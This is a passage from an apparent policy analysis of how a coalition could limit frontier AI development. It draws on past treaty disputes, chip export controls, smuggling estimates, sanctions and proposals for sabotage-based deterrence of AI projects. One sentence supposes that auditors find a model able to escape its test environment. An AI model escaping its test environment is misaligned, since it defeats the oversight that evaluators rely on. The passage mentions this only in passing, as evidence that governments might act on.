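The denial of supplies made nuclear power slower and more expensive for India. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at about half their capacity. But it had still designed its own reactors, built its own weapons and stayed out of the treaty. The suppliers changed their minds because India had become a large potential customer and, for the United States, a useful counterweight to China, though it never had much ability to punish them.

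President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear cooperation in 2005. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so all 45 members had to agree to an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions but gave way under American pressure in September 2008. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing and tightened its export controls.

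Supporters of the deal could fairly say that it widened control. Inspectors got into reactors that India had kept closed through 34 years of being denied nuclear trade, and India promised not to spread technology for making bomb material. But the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors, and imported fuel let India save its own uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated India's stockpile at 60 to 70 warheads in early 2009 and about 180 in January 2025, though some of that growth would have happened without the deal.

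The exemption was also unfair to countries that had kept the bargain. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT, while India kept its weapons and still gained access to nuclear trade. Pakistan wanted the same treatment but didn't get it, and has since blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. On balance, the deal looks more like a reward for refusal, though it gave the suppliers some control over civilian reactors that they would not otherwise have had.

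India remains outside the NPT. It has also not been able to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because China objects.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and trade of antipersonnel mines, even in war. The 35 states that have not joined include the United States, China, Russia and India, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

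The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty and the major powers outside it put little pressure on each other. The parties imposed no charge or trade penalty on outsiders and relied on making anti-personnel mines disreputable. The major powers had no reason to fight a treaty that placed no burden on them. The United States followed parts of it for long periods, and had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed.

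This worked surprisingly well. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 15 that still make them or have not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. Open trade in the mines almost stopped. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 current parties report having none in stock.

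Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). All five had left by early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

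Ukraine couldn't leave the Mine Ban Treaty because states can't withdraw during an armed conflict (Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025)). In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty also doesn't allow, and it now makes and uses antipersonnel mines. It had already received some from the United States in late 2024. The Trump administration has since reversed earlier American limits on their use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

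At least 22 parties expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the five countries that left faced few consequences. The treaty hasn't collapsed, though. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have joined since the start of 2025, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

McBride and Thierer claim that states cheat when their security is threatened. That fits Ukraine, but the other five states gave six months' notice and left legally. The difference would matter for an AI agreement, because other parties could respond much sooner to an open withdrawal than to a secret breach.

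### What explains the outcomes?

| Case | Could the holdout retaliate? | Were members united? | Could they gain without it? | Was security at stake? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Framework | Yes, with visa bans, port fees and sanctions | No | A little, through regional charges | No | Two-year delay and a weaker draft |
| EU airline charge | Yes, through aircraft orders and routes | Less so after Airbus lost orders | Yes, on flights within Europe | No | Long-haul flights exempt |
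| Minimum tax | Yes, by taxing foreign investors | Mostly, until the G7 gave way | Yes, from other companies | No | American groups exempt from two rules |
| India and the NPT | Hardly, but it was a valuable customer and partner | Mostly, until Washington changed sides | Yes | Yes | Nuclear trade without membership |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes, but it had no need to | Yes, until 2025 | Yes | Yes, near Russia | 162 parties after five exits |

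The power to retaliate best explains what happened with shipping, aviation and tax. In each dispute, the members tried to charge companies from a country that objected, and that country retaliated against something else they valued. This weakens Barrett's argument that penalties on the regulated good are less likely to start a trade war, because the holdout can choose to retaliate in a different area. The United States has few merchant ships, so in the shipping dispute it threatened to restrict sailors' shore leave and diplomats' visas.

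Retaliation doesn't explain the other two cases. The United States could have punished countries for joining the Mine Ban Treaty but never needed to, and India got its exemption mostly because other countries wanted to trade with it.

The disunity among members that seems to have caused failure was partly a result of the pressure. In April 2025, 80% of the countries that voted for or against the shipping framework supported it. Six months later, only 46% voted against postponing it. The EU was much more united over airlines, with a law in force and a court judgment on its side, and it still retreated. Voting rules still seem to matter, because an opponent of the shipping framework needs only a little more than a third of the votes to stop its adoption.

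More of a rule survived when members could benefit from it without the holdout. Cutting carbon emissions from flights between Paris and Rome still helps if flights from Beijing are exempt, and a country that clears its minefields is safer even if China keeps a stockpile of mines. The shipping framework was harder to limit to willing states, because the same ship may serve Rotterdam, Lagos and Houston. The EU charges ships that use its ports, but shipowners want a global scheme to replace such charges.

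Security explains why India accepted decades of expensive isolation and why Poland wants millions of mines. Security was not at stake in the other three disputes, but the major powers still won them. David Goldwyn, a former American diplomat, told Friedman and colleagues that Washington's response to the shipping fee was like using a cruise missile on a traffic violation. A government that reacts this strongly to a shipping fee would probably go further to protect its AI industry.

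These cases are some of the best-known disputes, so they make major powers look more stubborn than they are. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but both fitted policies it had already chosen, which a limit on frontier AI would not.

### How closely do these cases resemble frontier AI?

The shipping dispute is the closest political match. The Trump administration opposes global control of AI in much the same terms as it used in that dispute, and it would be pressuring many of the same countries. Some signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, such as Kenya and Moldova, would find American sanctions or visa bans painful. The United States would also be in a much stronger position than it was at the IMO, because it is a minor shipping nation but the leading AI power. It could threaten to withhold the chips and models that the members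 use.

Delay would also do more damage to an AI agreement than to the shipping rules. A two-year delay in the shipping rules means more emissions and more ships built for oil, each of which lasts about 25 years (ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026)). If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, it falls between 9-fold and 3,600-fold in two years. A compute cap that negotiators drafted in 2026 might be nearly useless by 2028.

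The members of an AI agreement could follow the model of the minimum tax and avoid a trade war by treating American rules as equivalent to their own and exempting American companies. This would make sense only if the American rules actually limited development, and the voluntary White House accord, which Washington could cite as its equivalent, doesn't. Exempting American companies from the minimum tax costs the members some revenue, but exempting them from a limit on AI would have left out 55% of the notable models produced in 2025. The danger from those models would also extend beyond the United States.

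A coalition could instead copy the EU's retreat and limit only its own developers. That works for carbon because every ton cut helps about equally. It would do little for AI safety if the coalition had few frontier developers to limit.

India's history is most relevant to plans to deny chips to a holdout. A chip embargo could hurt faster than a uranium embargo, because chips become obsolete in a few years while reactors run for decades. Very few companies can make advanced chips, whereas India also had some uranium of its own. But China has far more money and industry than India had in 1974, and American export controls have already given it a strong reason to make its own chips. The coalition would also have to stay united when one member decided that the holdout's business was too valuable to give up.

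The success of the Mine Ban Treaty is a limited precedent for frontier AI. Most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, so they lost little by giving them up, and a mine harms people near where it was laid. Frontier AI is far more valuable, and a dangerous model in one country could harm people everywhere. Banks and hospitals might avoid Castrel's models if using them became shameful, but Castrel's government would still want the models for itself.

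Finke thinks that parties to an AI agreement might try to leave if a non-party had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than theirs. Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, when Russia already had mines, and left only after Russia invaded Ukraine. With AI, steady progress in Castrel's data centres might be enough to make the parties reconsider, even without an invasion.

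## What could a coalition do to a state that keeps building?

A coalition could refuse to sell chips to the holdout, forbid its own researchers and companies to help, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres. A chip embargo would probably stop a small state that had few chips. American export controls have slowed China without stopping it. The United States would be the hardest target, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips. Sabotage might delay any of these countries, but against a nuclear power it could start a war.

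### Who makes AI chips?

Making an AI chip requires a design, a factory, lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. A few companies dominate each of these.

| Step | Leading companies | Countries | How concentrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon | United States | One company has 80% or more |
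| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | One company makes them all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three companies dominate |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. The chip supply companies are also concentrated in the United States and four friendly places: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

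Denying a state chipmaking equipment limits it for longer than denying it chips, because chips last only a few years and a country with its own chip factories can keep replacing them. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore restricts equipment more tightly. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, in case the buyer built up a chip industry and then left the agreement. Parties would presume against selling either chips or equipment to a non-party.

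### What have export controls done to China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with help from the other supplier countries. The aim is to keep China behind, not to limit frontier AI everywhere, but the controls are the best evidence of what a chip embargo can do.

China has much less computing power than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

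Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, and NVIDIA to make 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million. The main bottleneck is memory. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own until after 2030.

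Smuggling has undone part of this. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had also bought restricted NVIDIA chips by including them in much larger contracts.

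Chinese companies have meanwhile taken over much of their home market for AI chips. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, says the company had about 95% of the market before the controls. By the first half of 2026 it had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Huang had an obvious interest in blaming the controls, but Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips when Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to China. The threat of an embargo will be less effective against a government that already discourages purchases it is free to make. China is still dependent for now, though, because NVIDIA leads in chips for frontier training, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*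 (2026).

These figures compare China with the United States, which makes sense if the aim is to win a race. A development limit would have to keep China below a fixed level, and the controls fall far short of that. At the chip speed used earlier, 880,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three days. Even if Huawei made 1% as much as NVIDIA, its 2026 output would equal about 230,000 H100s, which could perform the same computation in under two weeks.

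Real training would take longer because Huawei's software is less mature, half of its 2026 chips are better suited to running models than to training them, and no developer would get a whole year's output. But to make that run last three years, a coalition would have to leave a Chinese developer with only about 2,600 H100s.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally avoid the limits on shipping chips by renting the same chips in data centres in other countries. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule intended to stop companies from doing this (BIS, 2026).

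National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule under which a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent out more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion, although customers with American parent companies are mostly exempt.

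A company with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule should prevent it from renting enough capacity in one place for a very large training run. It could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in 39 days. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share work, but a customer might rent from several of them through different companies without telling any data centre about the others.

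It is also unclear whether the rule will last. BIS used to say that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law to change this, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. In a short time, Washington has both loosened controls on the H200 and tightened them on rented chips. An AI agreement that relied on American controls would be vulnerable to similar policy changes.

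### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes restricting chip sales according to how well the buyer's government regulates AI, rather than mostly by the buyer's nationality, as American export controls do. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that had passed these checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already restricts nuclear trade in this way, by forbidding its parties to export nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA inspections.

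To keep buying chips from the coalition, a government might have to make its developers assess the risks before a frontier training run, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centres and let independent experts test a model before release. In time, regulators might also have to approve each run in advance, which would let them limit development. A country that didn't meet these conditions could fix its rules and start buying chips again.

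Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting with a registry of who owns each advanced chip. At first, only six companies would have to report: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow.

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would also ban imports of products made with uncertified AI, but such products would be very hard to trace. Belfield's penalty covers only chips. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so most of the electronics trade could continue unchanged.

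Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and methods that need less computing power. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to earn access to chips. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments found that smuggling was too small to matter much, but that is no longer safe to assume if smugglers have supplied a third of China's computing power.

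Belfield expects the agency to start without China but argues that the agreement would still offer Beijing more than the current controls do, because China could regain access to chips by meeting the standards. That offer is worth less now that Beijing is discouraging purchases of American chips. A more basic problem is that the United States would have to enforce the scheme against others, but the current administration would be unlikely to let an international agency judge US regulation.

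### Would a chip embargo stop the holdout?

The effect of an embargo depends on what the holdout already has and on whether the suppliers can afford to offend it.

| Holdout | Who has leverage over it? | What would it still have? | How could it retaliate? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small state | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | A small, ageing stock of chips | Hardly at all | Stops it, if the embargo comes early |
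| China | The same five | Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and existing data centres | By withholding critical minerals | Slows it |
| United States | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Most of the world's AI chips, NVIDIA's designs and Micron's memory | With trade restrictions, technology controls and threats to end military protection | Slows growth, if the suppliers dare to act |

Suppose a small state owns 2,000 H100s when the embargo begins. It would need almost four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of the chips might fail before it finished. With 50,000 H100s, it would need about two months. The coalition would therefore have to act before the state built up a large stock of chips, and also stop it from renting chips abroad.

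China could weaken an embargo on Avela by selling it Huawei chips, although Huawei has few to spare while Chinese companies are short of computing power. If China joined the coalition, Avela would have almost no one left to buy from. MIRI argues that no country outside the coalition could then make state-of-the-art AI chips. It also proposes offering Avela supervised computing time for useful applications, so that joining would bring more than an end to the embargo.

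Against China, the same five suppliers could tighten their existing controls, and memory is probably the best place to start. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China made for Huawei in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. But Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage over Huawei in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. And China has stayed fairly close to the frontier despite its chip shortage, about seven months behind the United States by Finke's estimate.

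China could also retaliate. It produces much of the world's critical minerals, and it has banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. After the remote-access rule came out, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, so China might suffer more from a complete break. Retaliation could still badly hurt smaller coalition members.

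The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. NVIDIA would struggle to make its best chips without TSMC, and TSMC needs ASML's machines. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all stopped supplying American companies, the growth of American computing power would slow sharply. But Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could keep training models on those chips for years.

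The suppliers would also take enormous risks by embargoing the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea and Japan rely on American troops. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate by disrupting the company's production. A joint embargo is technically plausible, but these governments seem very unlikely to agree to one unless they are already very frightened of American AI.

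### Could a coalition withhold knowledge?

The MIRI draft's ban on funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research also covers helping people in other countries, including by supplying them with tools and chips. It applies to projects split between countries, so if a company in one party state hired an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

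MIRI worries that a few well-chosen researchers could greatly help a holdout. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue prohibited work. In practice, a party could arrest them only if they came home or visited a country willing to hand them over.

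Paying AI researchers to do something else might work better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 gave former weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI proposes similar jobs for AI developers. A holdout would then have to offer more money to recruit them, and many would probably prefer a well-paid legal job to exile.

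A coalition's measures would not remove knowledge that is already public. Anyone can read how the transformer, the design behind today's language models, works. According to one estimate that MIRI cites, it cut the computation needed to train a model about sevenfold. A holdout can also download open models and improve them. The MIRI draft cites American controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, as a precedent for restricting technical knowledge. That precedent is discouraging, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

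The American rule on rented chips issued in November also repealed an unenforced control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A coalition that wanted to deny models to a holdout would have to restore such a control and extend it to models that developers give away.

Avela would lose the most from a ban on assistance, because it has few experts of its own. China would lose less, since its companies already train strong models, but it would have less to copy if American developers stopped publishing their methods and releasing new models. A ban would hardly slow American labs, which already lead the field.

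### Sanctions and protective actions

If a holdout kept building despite these measures, the MIRI draft would allow parties to take "protective actions" under Article XII. Except in an emergency, they should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy the hardware by military force.

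Suppose satellite images and a defector's documents show that Castrel is about to start a training run far above the cap. A party could attack if it had credible evidence and the attack was necessary and proportionate. As soon as it was safe, it would have to announce its targets and what Castrel must do to end the attack. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow Castrel's government, and it would have to stop once Castrel had halted its work on the run or lost the chips. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, so the United States or China might help to judge its own attack.

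Sanctions alone have a poor record against governments that think their survival is at stake. MIRI admits that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some banned goods also get through, and Fortune (2026) reports that American-made chips still turn up in the cruise missiles Russia fires at Ukraine. These are ordinary chips, much easier to obtain than the ones used to train AI, but the case shows how hard it is to control goods once they have left the factory.

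MIRI cites Iran as an example of the use of force. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Stuxnet seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, since the programme was still a target 15 years later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

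### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project. They might start with a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run and, if that fails, bomb the data centre. Each government knows that its rivals can do this, so it has less reason to try.

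Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. Their approach would apply even to holdouts that no embargo could stop. For example, China can't cut off America's chip supply, but it could threaten an American data centre.

That threat is also the main danger, because a strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which might well strike back. Even a cyberattack could escalate if it damaged the electricity grid or the victim mistook it for the start of a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, because a state that expects a rival to use AGI to dominate it has a reason to attack first. They still think carefully designed deterrence might be safer than racing.

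Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can make escalation less likely. Rivals could agree in advance on the steps between spying and bombing, much as nuclear powers learned to signal their intentions, and they could build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but they would do much less to prevent escalation if the government under attack believed that losing its AI project meant losing its independence.

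It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. States can recognise a nuclear missile in flight, but a new data centre might be meant for building superintelligence or for serving ordinary customers, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm that no satellite can see. A rival might therefore bomb a harmless business or wait until it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, partly through inspections. But rivals would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous, so deterrence would need some of the same rules as a treaty.

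MIRI's compute thresholds would provide a clearer trigger. Its researchers argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and allows for safeguards against misuse. But Article XII also allows action against a state that "imminently intends" to break the limits, and an attacker would have to infer that intent from intelligence. Governments can badly misjudge such evidence, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

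Sabotage would also have to keep working. If saboteurs had an 80% chance of stopping each of Castrel's attempts, there would still be a 67% chance that at least one of five succeeded. Castrel could keep backup copies of its models, move its chips into bunkers or spread them across many sites. Deterrence doesn't have to stop every attempt if the expected losses persuade Castrel not to try, but a government that expected success to let it dominate the world might accept losing four data centres to get a fifth that worked.

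The legal case for using force is also weak. The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, and any resulting catastrophe could be an accident that happens months or years later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

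The MIRI draft claims that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may have to begin before anyone builds it. The treaty's parties could endorse that view among themselves, but this would not bind a state outside the treaty or override the UN Charter. The Security Council could authorise an attack on Avela, but China and the United States would each veto an attack on themselves. MIRI answers that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. The strikes on Iran showed that this is true, but Castrel could use the same argument to defend its decision to keep building.

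## What could a coalition do without the United States and China?

A coalition of middle powers couldn't stop American or Chinese companies from training frontier models, but it could make the work slower and more expensive. It could also bar those companies from selling untested models in much of the world. Under the most ambitious plan, the coalition would threaten both superpowers with an embargo. The governments that might form such a coalition have so far agreed to much less, and many rely on American technology and military protection.

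No middle power has much influence alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting of policy specialists in Ottawa, where one adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition.

### The middle-power agreement

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) contains the fullest plan. It leaves the technical rules to a framework such as Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft, which include the compute cap, the chip register and the restrictions on research. It adds a way for a group of countries to push others into accepting those rules when neither superpower has joined.

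Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose a penalty at the same time, so that an outsider would know what to expect and would have no ringleader to retaliate against.

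In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. This claim has the same legal weakness as the one in the MIRI draft, and it is hard to see who would act on it. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over a training run would be barely credible.

According to the plan, such drastic measures are justified because AI differs from nuclear weapons, with which rivals can deter each other indefinitely. A state that automated every important step of AI research might build a lead that nobody could close.

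The red lines would be awkward to set. If members adopted MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and promised targeted sanctions against any state whose companies exceeded it, they would have to sanction both the United States and China on the first day, because American and Chinese companies passed that level long ago. Members could set the line above today's largest training runs, but then they would be accepting everything that developers had already built. A grace period might be the best compromise, though both superpowers could use it to stockpile chips.

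The agreement would take effect only when members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, to avoid a confrontation before they were strong enough. Until then, governments could show each other that they were willing to take part, but they would not have to punish anyone.

### Would the signatories of the Call be enough?

The launch list for the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published by the President of Finland, is the best available guide to which countries might be interested in this agreement, though signing the Call doesn't commit a government to anything like it. The table uses rounded 2025 figures from the IMF for GDP at market exchange rates (about $117 trillion for the world) and from the UN for population (about 8.2 billion).

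| Members | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries | $18.1 trillion | 15% | 0.50 billion | 6% |
| The 20 and the rest of the EU | $29.4 trillion | 25% | 0.78 billion | 9% |
| The 20 and India | $22.2 trillion | 19% | 1.96 billion | 24% |
| The 20, the rest of the EU and India | $33.5 trillion | 29% | 2.24 billion | 27% |
| The 20, the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | $39.5 trillion | 34% | 1.02 billion | 12% |

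The 20 countries fail both the GDP test and the population test by themselves. With the whole EU, they pass the GDP test comfortably but still have less than half the population they need. The figures that include the whole EU are probably more realistic, because the EU makes trade policy for all its members and a member such as Germany couldn't easily restrict American imports alone.

Adding India alone would close the population gap. If the other 19 EU countries stayed out, the group would also need a little more GDP, which South Korea or Brazil could add. Without India, even a group with every EU country would need several very large countries to join, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

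More governments have shown interest since September. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries, including Romania's foreign minister, took part in a later online meeting about the Call, and that experts will discuss possible international mechanisms. But if 11 countries of Romania's size joined the original 20, the group would still have less than 9% of the world's population.

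The population test would therefore give India something close to a veto. Washington might be able to keep the coalition from passing it just by persuading India, whose priority is access to AI, not to join. A GDP test alone would be much easier to pass and would measure economic pressure better, but a coalition made up mostly of rich countries would look less legitimate to the rest of the world.

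### Making market access depend on testing

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a milder plan in an October 2026 commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A group of middle powers would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies tested their models before release and accepted independent audits. The members would also share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. By the same rough figures, those countries have about 29% of world GDP and about 29% of world population, so they would pass both of the stricter agreement's tests.

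Companies would probably accept this condition with little resistance. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Ten companies have also promised to allow some independent testing by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, the text from Macron's November meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. A rule on market access would let the members enforce them, at least against companies that want to sell in their markets.

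But a testing condition applies only to the models a company sells, so it doesn't limit which models the company develops. A developer in Castrel, the hypothetical country with its own frontier companies, could train a very large model, find that it can help a novice make a pathogen, and keep it for internal research while submitting a smaller model for testing. If the smaller model passed, the developer would have fully met the condition and could still use the dangerous model to design an even more capable successor.

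The members could close part of this gap by auditing the company as well as its products. They might deny market access to any developer that wouldn't show auditors its unreleased models or that had trained one above a cap. This would use market access to limit development itself. It would also be far more disruptive for everyone, because the members would lose the products of any developer that refused, and the leading developers might all refuse. The US government could even forbid American companies to comply. The US Senate voted to give it a similar power during the dispute over the EU's carbon charge on airlines.

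Testing might still help bring about a limit later. If auditors from several countries found that a new model could escape its test environment, governments that doubt the danger would have to respond to evidence they had helped collect. A company that expected to lose a third of its customers if it failed a test would have a reason to train more carefully, although not necessarily to train less.

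### Leverage and dependence

Middle powers have products that American AI companies need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, among other products. But it advises them not to use these supplies as a weapon, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It aims to preserve the middle powers' freedom to choose between suppliers, a much more modest goal than forcing a superpower to stop building frontier AI.

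One reason for caution is that the United States could hurt the coalition faster than the coalition could hurt it. In June 2026, an American export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Brookings explains that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. A Dutch embargo on lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because factories would keep using the machines they already had. An embargo on memory chips would probably do damage sooner. Either embargo would also push the superpowers to build their own supply chains, so it might work for only a few years.

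The coalition's own AI industry couldn't fill the gap in the meantime. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, while the EU and its governments are offering up to €10 billion for large AI data centres. Those centres aren't expected to open before about mid-2028. Japan's most promising project, Noetra, is developing models for robots and factories, but it plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from NVIDIA, an American company. South Korea has done better than most, producing eight of the notable models of 2025. A Korean model might be good enough for a bank's customer service, but a coalition that banned American and Chinese AI services would leave its own companies with weaker tools than their competitors.

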